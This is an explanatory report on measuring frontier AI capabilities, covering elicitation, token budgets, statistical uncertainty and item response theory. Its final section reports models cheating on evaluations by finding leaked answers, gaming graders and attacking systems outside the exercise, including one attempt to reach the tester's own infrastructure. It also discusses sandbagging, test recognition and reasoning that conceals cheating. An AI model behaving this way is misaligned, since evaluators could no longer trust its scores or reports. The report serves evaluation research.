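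An elicitation experiment measures a difference, so it needs a baseline. If a model scores 40% with a new scaffold, the tester needs to know what it scored without the scaffold, on the same tasks and with the same token budget. Otherwise, the improvement may come from the extra tokens the scaffold used.

To prevent leakage, the Network recommends splitting the items into three sets with no overlap. Evaluators use an exploratory set of two to five items to see how the model behaves, and a tuning set of roughly 70–80% of the items to choose prompts and settings. They hold out the remaining 20–30% for the reported result and do not look at those items until they finish tuning.

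A tester with 200 items might use 5 to explore, 150 to tune and 45 for the final score. If the model then scores near 50%, the standard error is about 7.5 percentage points, and a 95% interval runs from roughly 35% to 65%. Using all 200 items for the score would give a standard error of about 3.5 points.

The tester accepts this loss of precision to avoid bias. Suppose 20 prompts all have a true success rate of 50%. On 150 items, each prompt's score will vary by about 4 points through luck. If the scores varied independently, the best of the 20 would score nearly 58%, and a tester who reported that score would overstate the success rate by nearly 8 points. Scores on the same items tend to rise and fall together, so the real bias would be smaller, but it grows with every prompt the tester tries. On the held-out items, the winning prompt would score about 50%.

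The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that the number of tuning items usually matters more than their share of the total. A tester choosing between a handful of prompts could tune on 60 items and hold out 135, which gives a standard error of 4.3 points. With fewer tuning items, the tester is less likely to pick the best prompt. That mistake is the safer one when the score is meant as a lower bound, because it can only make the reported score too low.

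Randomly splitting tasks into a tuning set and a test set may not be enough. If ten exercises use the same vulnerable program and fall into both sets, a prompt tuned on some of them will have an unfair advantage on the others. Very expensive tests may have too few tasks to split. McFadyen and colleagues had 12 FrontierMath problems, and an entire cyber range may count as one task. Testers then have to tune on other tasks and assume the settings carry over.

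### How token budgets hide ability

Evaluators usually cap an agent's tokens, steps, time or spending. Until recently these caps rarely changed the results, because agents lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes, so larger budgets mostly wasted money. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that the caps began to matter with models released around November 2025.

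UK AISI ran the study with Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems. Each tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of its private cyber tasks. UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one step of the agent's loop. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so UK AISI used compaction, which condenses the earlier history so that the agent can keep working. Irregular used a similar method.

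Recent models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers typically allow. About 8% of UK AISI's tasks yielded a solution only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget:

success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(tokens)

Each doubling of the budget therefore adds about b points. In a hypothetical example from UK AISI, a model scores 5% at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. Those budgets are 4.6 doublings apart, so b is about 5.4 points, and the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt.

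UK AISI's runs cost about $10 each on average at the 50-million limit, and none cost more than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model, which a government can afford. Tests with many models, longer tasks and more repetitions cost much more.

The study covered only cyber tasks, could not cleanly separate the scaffold's effect from the model's, and used too few runs to estimate success rates precisely. UK AISI also noted that METR's results suggested a weaker effect on some software engineering tasks.

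UK AISI and Irregular propose choosing a budget by looking at the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. As the budget grows, the cost per success starts high, falls as the model begins to solve tasks, and rises again when the extra tokens go mostly to attempts that fail. UK AISI suggests using the lowest point as a guide. This is the most economical budget, but it can still understate what the model can do. Suppose an attempt costs $2 on average with a small budget and succeeds 20% of the time, for $10 per success. With a larger budget, it costs $10 and succeeds 30% of the time, for about $33 per success. A tester who stopped at the smaller budget would miss a third of the successes possible with the larger one, even though a well-funded attacker would willingly pay $33 for each success.

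### More compute and the apparent speed of progress

UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from summer 2026, extended the work to software, mathematics, academic questions and healthcare. In the underlying study, McFadyen and colleagues ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, spanning three generations, on five benchmarks. Each model attempted each task five times with feedback and five times without, using the same scaffold throughout. Earlier data from two UK AISI cyber tests brought the total to 12 models. For the five main benchmarks, the researchers compared scores at much larger budgets with scores at the budgets other evaluators typically use.

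| Benchmark | Typical budget (upper end) | Largest budget tested | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 tokens | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

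The two large gains are imprecise, with margins of error of 10 to 11 points. The size of a gain also depends on the starting token limit. UK AISI's summary reports a rise of about 25% on the two software benchmarks between 1 million and 10 million tokens. This is compatible with the small gains in the table because software evaluators often already allow more than 1 million tokens.

A flat curve can also come from the test's own stopping rules. McFadyen and colleagues ended an attempt when a second AI model judged that three answers in a row were equivalent. Without feedback, 92% to 100% of attempts on FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench ended this way before the tokens ran out, so a larger budget could not have helped them. Another scaffold might have got the models unstuck, so McFadyen and colleagues describe weak gains as a property of their protocol.

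A model's score curve counts as flat here if, at the largest budget, it is rising by less than one point for each tenfold increase in tokens. By that standard, all ten models tested on UK AISI's capture-the-flag exercises were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, a UK AISI cyber range with 32 steps, the oldest and newest of five models had levelled off, probably because the oldest could get no further and the newest already completed most of the steps.

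Longer tasks need larger budgets. UK AISI compared the time a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens that any agent used to solve it, across 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. It found

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^γ, with γ between about 0.7 and 1.0

A fixed cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. UK AISI says a minute-long task uses thousands of tokens and a week-long one uses billions. These figures are best treated as rough estimates, because a 40-hour week is only 2,400 times as long as a minute and the formula doesn't allow so steep a rise in tokens.

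The token cap also changes how fast models appear to improve. On UK AISI's cyber tasks, the leading models' time horizon at an 80% success rate was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and roughly 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained proportionally more from the larger budget than older ones, so the trend for models released over the previous year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

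UK AISI had earlier estimated, using the smaller budget, that horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. A trend 60% steeper would double them about every three months (4.7 / 1.6 ≈ 2.9), though this conversion is rough because the 4.7-month figure covers a longer period. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because the estimate comes from one set of narrow cyber tasks and UK AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

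According to METR (2026), evaluators can report a score alone if it hardly changes with spending and the budget was reasonable, but the measure has to account for spending if more of it greatly improves the score. UK AISI does this by reporting the whole curve of score against spending. A reader can then look up the score at the budget a particular attacker could afford, and look again when tokens become cheaper.

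### Identical conditions or the best for each model

Suppose model A scores 40% and model B 30% with the same prompt. With a prompt tuned for each, A scores 45% and B 50%. Both comparisons are accurate, but the first measures performance with a shared prompt and the second measures performance after tuning.

Testing models under identical conditions is useful for studying the conditions themselves, such as whether a new scaffold helps, and for a buyer who will use the same prompt with whichever model scores best. It also makes trends easier to interpret, because a rise in the score cannot come from a larger budget or a better scaffold. But the comparison can still be unfair, because the shared prompt may happen to suit one model and a shared token cap may limit the newest models most. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing model generations under the same protocol, at matched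 budgets across a wide range.

When a government wants to know whether a model has crossed a dangerous capability threshold, testers should test each model under the conditions in which it performs best, because an attacker has no reason to use a prompt that works badly. But testers rarely put equal effort into every model. If they spend six weeks on one and two days on another, the difference in scores partly reflects the difference in effort. They can limit this by giving each model the same number of tuning hours and the same held-out items, and by publishing the scores from before and after tuning side by side.

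The best conditions also depend on the attacker. UK AISI's protocol matches elicitation to the skills, expertise and computing resources of different attackers. The novice in the accountancy-firm example could buy more tokens but probably could not build a team of cooperating agents. A state's hackers could do both. Testing with every available technique would overstate what the novice could do, unless someone publicly released the scaffold.

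### When testers can infer that an ability is absent

Testers can't try every possible prompt, tool and budget, so they need a reason to stop. They often stop because they run out of time, but that is no evidence that the model lacks the ability. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* examines when failed attempts to elicit a capability can limit the estimated risk, and calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question".

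One way to test methods for finding a model's abilities is to hide an ability and see which methods reveal it. *The Elicitation Game* did this with models trained to show certain abilities only when given a password. Fine-tuning was the best way to draw out the abilities without the password, and combinations of prompting techniques worked reasonably well on some models. But on models that had also undergone circuit-breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing, only fine-tuning and training against refusals succeeded. A tester who tried only prompts on those models would have wrongly concluded that the ability was absent. The researchers planted these abilities, and a natural one may be easier or harder to find. Models that hide abilities on their own initiative are a separate problem.

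The experiment also suggests a way to check a failed search before relying on it. Testers can try the same methods on a model they know has the ability. If the methods miss it there, their failure on the new model is weak evidence that the ability is absent.

Testers can then look at the remaining failures. Transcripts full of refusals, crashed tools or near misses are a reason to keep going. Stopping is easier to justify when the transcripts show the model misunderstanding the task, several different techniques have not improved results on the tuning set, and the curve has flattened at a budget beyond the attacker's means. UK AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model still solves harder tasks when given more tokens.

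Repeated failure is weak evidence of inability here, as it was with the ten novices who all failed. If the model never reaches the accountancy firm's file server in 30 independent attempts, its true chance of success could still be as high as 9.5% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker who could make 20 attempts would have an 86% chance of getting in. Testers need either many more attempts or evidence from the transcripts that the model was far from succeeding.

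A finding that a model lacks a capability can also become outdated. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, advises testing again when new agent frameworks or elicitation methods appear. A company can therefore defend a claim that its model would not have enabled a specified kind of attacker who had a stated budget and the techniques available on the date of the test. To show that the model lacks the capability altogether, the company would have to rule out every possible way of eliciting it, which nobody yet knows how to do.

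## Estimating scores and their uncertainty

Suppose testers fix the prompts, tools and token budget for an intrusion test, then run a model five times on each of 100 exercises. It succeeds in 60% of the 500 runs. The margin of error on that 60% depends on whether the testers are estimating the model's success rate on these 100 exercises or on all the similar exercises that someone might have written. The margin is nearly three times as large for the wider class.

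NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the February 2026 document NIST AI 800-3, calls the two quantities benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, while generalized accuracy is performance across the broader set of similar questions. Evaluators often report a single percentage without saying which they mean. Benchmark accuracy is enough for a developer checking whether an update has broken anything on a fixed list of tasks. An official worried about accountancy firms needs generalized accuracy, because no attacker will face those 100 exercises.

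### Why more attempts cannot replace more items

A model may solve an exercise on one attempt and fail it on the next. Statisticians call this within-item variance. The model also does better on some exercises than on others, so a different set of 100 would have produced a different score. That is between-item variance. With n items and K attempts at each, the variance of the average score is

between-item variance / n + within-item variance / (nK)

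This gives the uncertainty in generalized accuracy if the items are a random sample of the wider class. The uncertainty in benchmark accuracy does not include the between-item term, because the items are fixed.

In this invented case, suppose the between-item variance is 0.14 and the within-item variance is 0.10, which add up to 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, as pass-or-fail scoring requires. For benchmark accuracy, the variance is 0.10/500 = 0.0002. The standard error is the square root of this, 1.4 percentage points, and the 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors, or 2.8 points. For generalized accuracy, the variance is 0.14/100 + 0.0002 = 0.0016, so the standard error is 4 points and the 95% margin is 7.8 points. The model's success rate is therefore about 57–63% on these exercises and 52–68% on exercises of this kind.

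| Design | Total runs | Margin for benchmark accuracy | Margin for generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 items, 5 attempts each | 500 | 2.8 points | 7.8 points |
| 100 items, 50 attempts each | 5,000 | 0.9 | 7.4 |
| 500 items, 1 attempt each | 500 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 items, 5 attempts each | 5,000 | 0.9 | 2.5 |

Ten times as many attempts barely change the margin for generalized accuracy, and even unlimited attempts would leave it at 7.3 points. Spreading the original 500 runs over 500 exercises cuts the margin to 4.3 points with no extra computing, but it requires writing 400 more exercises. With only one attempt per exercise, the testers also cannot tell a model that is inconsistent on every exercise from one that always solves some and never solves others, so they cannot work out the margin for benchmark accuracy.

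Many evaluators use a simpler formula, the standard deviation of the question scores divided by √n. According to NIST, this gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. NIST also tried generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each question's difficulty along with each AI model's ability. The mixed models often gave narrower intervals on data from 22 leading AI models and three public benchmarks. They need more assumptions about the data, which evaluators can partly check.

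Some pairs of models in NIST's data may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a reader who confused the two could conclude too early that one model is better. The relative size of the two variances also differs between tests. A group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. Compared with the logic test, their results on the table problems varied less between attempts at the same question but more between questions. Extra attempts would therefore reduce uncertainty more on the logic test, while extra questions would reduce it more on the table problems.

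All these margins assume that items are independent. Suppose the 100 exercises came from 20 vulnerable programs, five from each, and the model's success rates on exercises about the same program had a correlation of 0.5. The between-item term would triple, and the margin for generalized accuracy would grow from 7.8 to 13 points. Llewellyn and Gray, in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, correct for this by grouping prompts with similar content before estimating uncertainty. On tests of how well models resist attacks, their method reduced the average error by between 4% and 73%.

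Adding items does not reduce variation from other sources. If a different scaffold would have changed the score by five points, running a thousand more exercises with the original scaffold would not reveal it. *AI Cartography* (2026) splits the variation in public leaderboard scores among the benchmark, the model's architecture, the contributor who submitted the score, tuning and deployment choices, and every combination of these factors. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) argues that more tasks will not always fix a ranking of agents. Scores also vary because of differences between laboratories, which a laboratory cannot measure alone.

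Comparisons between models are often more precise than the separate scores suggest. Suppose a rival model scores 68% on the same 100 exercises, also with a margin of 7.8 points. The two intervals overlap. But if both models tend to do badly on the same exercises, much of the uncertainty cancels out when the testers subtract one model's score from the other's on each exercise. If the correlation between these scores is 0.7, the 8-point difference has a margin of 6 points, which is good evidence that the rival is better. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends reporting this paired difference with its own interval.

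### Average success and pass@k

Two models with the same average success rate can present very different dangers. Suppose model C solves the same 10 of 100 tasks on every attempt and always fails the other 90, while model D has a 10% chance of solving each task. Both average 10%. With ten independent attempts per task, C still solves only 10% of the tasks, but D solves about 65% at least once. This is because all of C's variance is between tasks, while all of D's is within tasks, from one attempt to the next. An attacker who can retry freely therefore gets far more from D.

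These are the models' pass@10 scores. Testers have to calculate pass@k for each task and then average the results. Putting the overall average into the formula would give 65% for both models. If the model succeeds in c of m attempts at a task, the usual estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of m. One success in five attempts gives a pass@1 of 20% and a pass@2 of 40%. The formula cannot give pass@10 from five attempts, so a tester interested in persistent attackers has a good reason to run more attempts at each item.

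*Don't Pass@k* (2025) argues against ranking models by pass@k, because the rankings take many samples to become stable. It proposes a Bayesian average instead, which combines the observed results with a prior, an assumption about which success rates are plausible before testing. In simulations and on competition mathematics problems, this produced stable rankings from fewer samples. The prior matters more in a test that models mostly fail. With a uniform prior, which treats all success rates as equally plausible, five failures out of five give an estimated success rate of 1/7, or 14%. That might not affect a ranking, but it would overstate the risk from a model that cannot do the task at all. The average also does not measure how likely an attacker is to succeed at least once in ten tries.

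### Nested data and HiBayES

Real evaluations have more layers than items and attempts. The exercises may belong to subdomains such as web attacks and password cracking, which in turn belong to domains such as cyber. UK AISI built its HiBayES software for such data. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, criticise "flat" analyses that ignore the layers. Their alternative is partial pooling, in which the estimate for each group of tasks draws on the results for related groups. In a simple version,

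estimate = w × group's own score + (1 − w) × average of all groups

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

where s² is the sampling variance of the group's score and τ² is the variance of true scores between groups. Suppose a model succeeds in 8 of 10 runs at writing exploits, it averages 50% over all groups, and true scores typically differ from that average by 10 points. Then τ² is 0.01, s² is about 0.025, and w is 0.29, so the estimate is 59%. With 800 successes in 1,000 runs, w would be 0.98 and the estimate 79%. HiBayES does this on a different scale and estimates all the quantities together, with a range for each.

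Partial pooling stops testers from overinterpreting a lucky run on a few tasks, but it could also hide a dangerous strength in one area. If the model really succeeds at 80% of exploit-writing tasks, a pooled estimate of 59% understates the risk until the testers collect more data. They should publish the raw result beside the pooled one and run more attempts if the two differ widely.

Luettgau and colleagues used the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, with 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. They estimated its success rate at 47% on coding (95% interval 44–49%) and 84% on reasoning (83–85%). HiBayES put overall performance at about 65%, the midpoint of the two domains. A plain average over all the questions is higher, about 78%, mostly because there were more than five times as many reasoning questions. The choice between the two figures depends on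 the purpose of the test rather than on statistics: 65% is appropriate if the domains matter equally, and 78% if the questions do.

UK AISI's *HiBayES* analysed a test of agents with ten repeats per task, in which many tasks were either always or never solved. A statistical model that allowed for this extra spread fitted the data better than one that treated each run as a coin toss. More reasoning effort improved the results of some AI models.

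The standard criticism of Bayesian methods is that the choice of prior is subjective. Luettgau and colleagues reply that analysts state their priors openly, so others can challenge them, and can simulate data from a prior to see whether it implies absurd results. This is fair, but it does not show that the intervals are accurate. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch (2026) ran simulations with a known true success rate and found that a hierarchical model's 94% intervals contained it only about 80% of the time when success rates differed moderately between items.

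Luettgau and colleagues' rule for declaring two models equivalent is also unreliable. They call two models equivalent when the narrower interval lies entirely inside the wider one. Suppose one model's interval is 48–52% and another's, based on only a few items, is 20–80%. Under this rule the models would be equivalent, although the second could be 25 points better. It is sounder to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then check whether the interval for the difference between the models excludes anything that large.

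### Checking autograders against human grades

An autograder can mark thousands of written answers that human experts would not have time to read. UK AISI's *LLM judges on trial* lists biases that other researchers have found in autograders, which tend to give higher marks to models from their own family and may favour longer answers, certain styles or particular keywords. Grading more answers makes the average more precise but leaves these biases in place.

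*Skewed Score* (2025) measures them by giving the same answers to people and autograders and fitting a model of the form

score = baseline + grader effect + AI model effect + effect of that grader on that AI model

The grader effect shows whether an autograder is more generous than a human. The last term can show whether it favours answers from models in its own family. Testers estimate both in the same analysis as the AI models' scores, so comparisons between models include the uncertainty about the grader. *Skewed Score* illustrates the method with simulated data, so its results don't measure how biased any real autograder is.

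A small set of human grades can also correct an autograder's score. Suppose an autograder passes 70% of 1,000 answers. An expert grades a random 100 of them, fails 10 that the autograder passed, and passes 4 that it failed. The autograder's pass rate is 6 points too high in this sample, so the corrected pass rate for all 1,000 answers is 64%. This is the idea behind prediction-powered inference. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* describes software that includes this method among its corrections.

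The corrected figure has a 95% margin of about 7.8 points, slightly narrower than the 9.4 points from the 100 human grades alone. Without the correction, the testers would have reported 70% with a margin of 2.8 points, a range too narrow to include the best estimate. The software does not make the correction with fewer than 15 human grades. Even with 15, the margin in this example would be about 19 points.

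The correction works only if the expert's sample is random. If the testers send the expert only the answers that look doubtful, they will learn how well the autograder grades doubtful answers, but not how well it grades the rest. Experts also disagree, and when they do, the correction brings the autograder closer to one expert's opinion, which may be wrong. Testers can have two experts grade some of the same answers to see how much their disagreement affects the result.

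### Deciding when to stop

Evaluators usually fix the number of attempts before they begin, so they may keep repeating tasks whose results are already clear. Pilditch, of UK AISI, wrote optstop, a tool that checks during the test whether to continue. By default, it calculates a 97% interval for the success rate and stops once the interval is less than 5 percentage points wide. It applies this rule both to repeated attempts at a single item and to whole groups of items. It can also stop when more data no longer narrow the interval. UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* explains that a group that meets neither condition runs to its full planned budget.

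Stopping early is most dangerous when success is rare. A model that has failed every attempt so far will produce a narrow interval near zero, although its next attempt might succeed. When estimated success falls below 1%, optstop multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the threshold, so the interval has to be less than 1 point wide to meet it. Pilditch connects this to pass@k, where one success in many attempts can show an ability that isn't apparent from the average.

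Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, most with 200 questions and ten attempts at each. He completed all the runs and recorded where optstop would have stopped. Stopping there would have saved 57% to 97% of the runs and changed scores by 0.6 points on average, and 2.2 at most, on a 100-point scale. Pooling the nine settings, he estimated that early stopping shifted scores by 0.03 points, with an interval from −0.2 to +0.3. Three of the settings were inconclusive when he analysed them separately.

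These savings come from a design with ten attempts at each of 200 questions, which leaves many runs to cut. Pilditch expects smaller savings from tests with fewer runs. Success rates never fell below about 5%, so the safeguard for rare successes was never triggered, and he checked it separately. In the settings that scored answers on a continuous scale, optstop stopped after 54 to 142 of the 2,000 runs, so it never tried many of the 200 questions. Skipping questions is acceptable for estimating an average, but less so for a misuse test in which one unusual success could change the conclusion.

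The tool also cannot make up for a shortage of items. In the invented intrusion test, the 97% margin for generalized accuracy would stay above 8 points even with unlimited attempts at the 100 exercises. If optstop ended testing because the interval was no longer shrinking, the testers would save money but still have an imprecise result. They could spend the savings on new exercises, or on the larger token budgets that recent agents need.

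### Placing models on one scale

Percentages make it awkward to compare models across tests of different difficulty. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. In its simplest form, the probability that a model with ability θ solves an item with difficulty δ is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The probability of success is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher, and 27% when it is one unit lower. Software estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole table of successes and failures.

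The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. Under this formula, known as the Rasch or one-parameter model, the logarithm of the odds is θ − δ. If two models attempt the same item, the difficulty cancels out and their log odds differ by θ_A − θ_B. Adding easy questions to a test can therefore change both models' percentages while leaving the gap between their abilities the same. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Models* gives this independence from the particular test as one reason for the formula's special status.

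The scale still lacks a unit like the degree. Its zero is arbitrary, and the difficulty cancels only if the formula describes the models correctly. AI testers can check this more directly than an exam board, because they can run a model on the same question a hundred times without earlier attempts affecting later ones. They can then see whether one model's advantage over another in log odds is the same from question to question.

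Item response theory can also save work. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* cites a project that reduced six benchmarks with 28,632 questions to less than 3% of that number. The theory can also reveal odd results, such as a capable model failing many easy items while solving much harder ones. Testers then have a reason to read the transcripts, even if the model's total score is unremarkable. The model might have refused the easy items, for example, or seen the hard ones in training.

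### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

In December 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight Chinese model, as a table of percentages on eight capability benchmarks. Kimi scored higher than Anthropic's Opus 4 on both mathematics tests and lower on both cyber tests. Readers who wanted to know which model was more capable overall had to decide how much each test should count.

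In April 2026 CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on nine benchmarks in cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To build a combined scale, CAISI fitted the one-parameter model to data from 35 AI models and 16 benchmarks. It then converted the models' estimated abilities to a scale like the one for chess ratings, on which an extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a task.

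| Model | Estimated ability, with 95% margin |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 ± 28 |
| Opus 4.6 | 999 ± 27 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 ± 28 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 ± 46 |

These estimates imply that on a task DeepSeek V4 Pro had a 50% chance of solving, Opus 4.6 had a chance of about 75% and GPT-5.5 about 93%. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's model was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results had suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked ones that DeepSeek did badly on. Two of the benchmarks were not public.

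CAISI reports the gap of "about 8 months" without a margin of error. A similar index from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, suggests how large that margin might be. Epoch estimates that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and its 90% interval for OpenAI's o1 model is 2.8 points wide. At that rate, the interval for a single model is equivalent to more than two months of progress, and a gap between two models includes the uncertainty in both.

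The assumption of a single ability is harder to defend. Under the one-parameter model, a more capable AI model should be more likely to solve every item. Yet DeepSeek V4 Pro scored slightly higher than Opus 4.6 on four of CAISI's nine benchmarks, including all three in mathematics, although it is 199 points behind on the scale. Some of these differences are small enough to be chance, since both models scored above 90% in mathematics. But DeepSeek trailed by 14 points on the cyber benchmark, 16 on a private software test and 17 on abstract reasoning. It may be better at mathematics than at hacking, or its training may have prepared it for the kinds of question in public tests. These explanations have different implications for misuse, and a single score cannot distinguish between them.

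The result also depends on the weights. CAISI weighted the five domains equally, and the benchmarks equally within each domain. On the nine benchmarks in its table, the cyber test and the abstract reasoning test would each get a fifth of the total weight, and each mathematics test a fifteenth. An official concerned with cyber-attacks might give mathematics no weight. UK AISI tested only cyber capabilities and found that two recent open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. This doesn't contradict CAISI's eight-month estimate, because the two institutes used different tasks and measured different things.

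CAISI uses the one-parameter model because it is simple and predicts results well. Desai and colleagues found that capability benchmarks with different labels often ranked models in similar orders, which independently supports the idea of something like a general ability. A statistical model with a separate ability for each domain would show DeepSeek's strengths and weaknesses more clearly, but it would have to estimate many more quantities from the same 35 AI models, which is already a small sample. Situational Intelligence's *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (2026) warns that AI benchmark data often depart from the method's usual conditions. An exam board may have thousands of pupils who learned separately, while many of the AI models come from the same few developers and probably share training methods and data.

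A statistical model can also predict well on average but poorly in the domain that matters most. CAISI ran DeepSeek on some of the 285 cyber challenges and used item response theory to estimate its results on the rest, which gave a score of 32%. If the calculation used a single measure of ability for all five domains, strong mathematics results could have raised the cyber estimate. CAISI has promised a fuller account of its method. It also capped the cyber test at one million tokens per task, weighted by type. UK AISI's experiments with token budgets suggest that a higher cap could have changed both the score and the gap. The margin of 28 points does not account for either source of uncertainty, because it assumes that the statistical model is right and the test conditions are fixed.

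## Models that cheat, recognise tests or underperform on purpose

A margin of error does not cover errors caused by the model's behaviour during the test. Suppose a model solves 30 of 100 intrusion exercises. The score overstates its ability to break into computers if it cheated by copying ten of the answers from the internet, and understates that ability if it was sandbagging and failed 20 exercises on purpose. Evaluation awareness makes the model's behaviour unrepresentative, because a model that follows the rules when it recognises a test may not follow them in a real company.

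### How often models cheat

In late 2025 Hamin and Edelman, of CAISI, reported on a search of the centre's old transcripts for cheating. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what testers want a task to measure and how the task is built, in a way that undermines the measurement. NIST's *Background* explains that cheating depends on the evaluator's intent rather than the model's. A model that comes across a leaked answer undermines the score even if nobody told it not to look.

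Hamin and Edelman distinguish solution contamination, in which the model gets hold of the answer, from grader gaming, in which it satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the task.

| Benchmark | How models cheated | Runs passed by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (capture-the-flag exercises) | Found published answers | at least 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs) | Looked up later versions of the code | at least 0.1% |
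| SWE-bench Verified | Passed the tests without properly fixing the bug | at least 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (known security flaws) | Caused the required effect without using the intended flaw | at least 4.8% |

Averages across models can mislead by hiding differences between them. OpenAI's o4-mini accounted for all five cases of grader gaming on SWE-bench Verified, about 1% of its 498 runs. Cheating in a small share of runs can also account for a large share of successes. If models had passed 20% of their CVE-Bench runs, nearly a quarter of those passes would have involved cheating. NIST mentions a larger effect at Scale AI, where performance fell by about 15% when the company blocked models' access to a website that hosted many benchmarks.

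CAISI had people confirm every successful case, so false alarms should be rare. Its search tool may have missed other cases, so the rates are lower bounds. Failed attempts were much more common. All 14 models in one analysis tried to guess the hidden string on at least one Cybench task, and none succeeded.

In July 2026, UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model the institute had checked for cheating attempted it. UK AISI counted attempts whether or not they worked. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises with a defined scope, and nobody prompted them to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates.

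| Model | Runs with a detected attempt |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

GPT-5.4's rate is based on 67 of 475 runs, so its margin of error is about 3 percentage points if the runs were independent. If the other models had similar numbers of runs, the order of the three OpenAI models could be due to chance.

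The attempts to cheat included searching for solutions online, attacking systems outside the exercise and probing the test software for answers. In one exercise that UK AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, a model tried to get into the institute's own test infrastructure from outside.

An automated monitor read the reasoning and actions in each run. UK AISI calls the rates lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts to cheat. Its staff tested the monitor on known examples to estimate how many it missed, and revised it several times to reduce false alarms, which would push the rates up. Staff review transcripts by hand and, to the best of their knowledge, no successful cheating remains in UK AISI's published results, so the rates do not mean that its published scores are inflated by similar amounts.

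The evidence on whether more capable models cheat more is mixed. UK AISI saw no clear trend across five models, which are too few to settle the question, and thinks the details of a model's training matter a great deal. NIST cites an experiment with impossible versions of common benchmarks, in which more capable models generally cheated more.

Asking the models about their cheating did not work well, because they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also unreliable. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, according to The Decoder, and in 40% of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases the reasoning gave no sign of an unauthorised action. Testers therefore have to check a model's actions as well as what it writes about them.

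### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its usual suite of software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same scaffold. METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, but this time it also calculated the 50% time horizon with those attempts discarded, and again with them counted as successes (METR, 2026).

| How METR scored cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
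|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | far outside the suite's reliable range |

An invented example shows why the estimates differ so much. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a skilled person 10 hours. It solves three properly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the testers discard the cheated attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. With β = 1, the time-horizon formula converts these rates to horizons of about 4, 10 and 23 hours.

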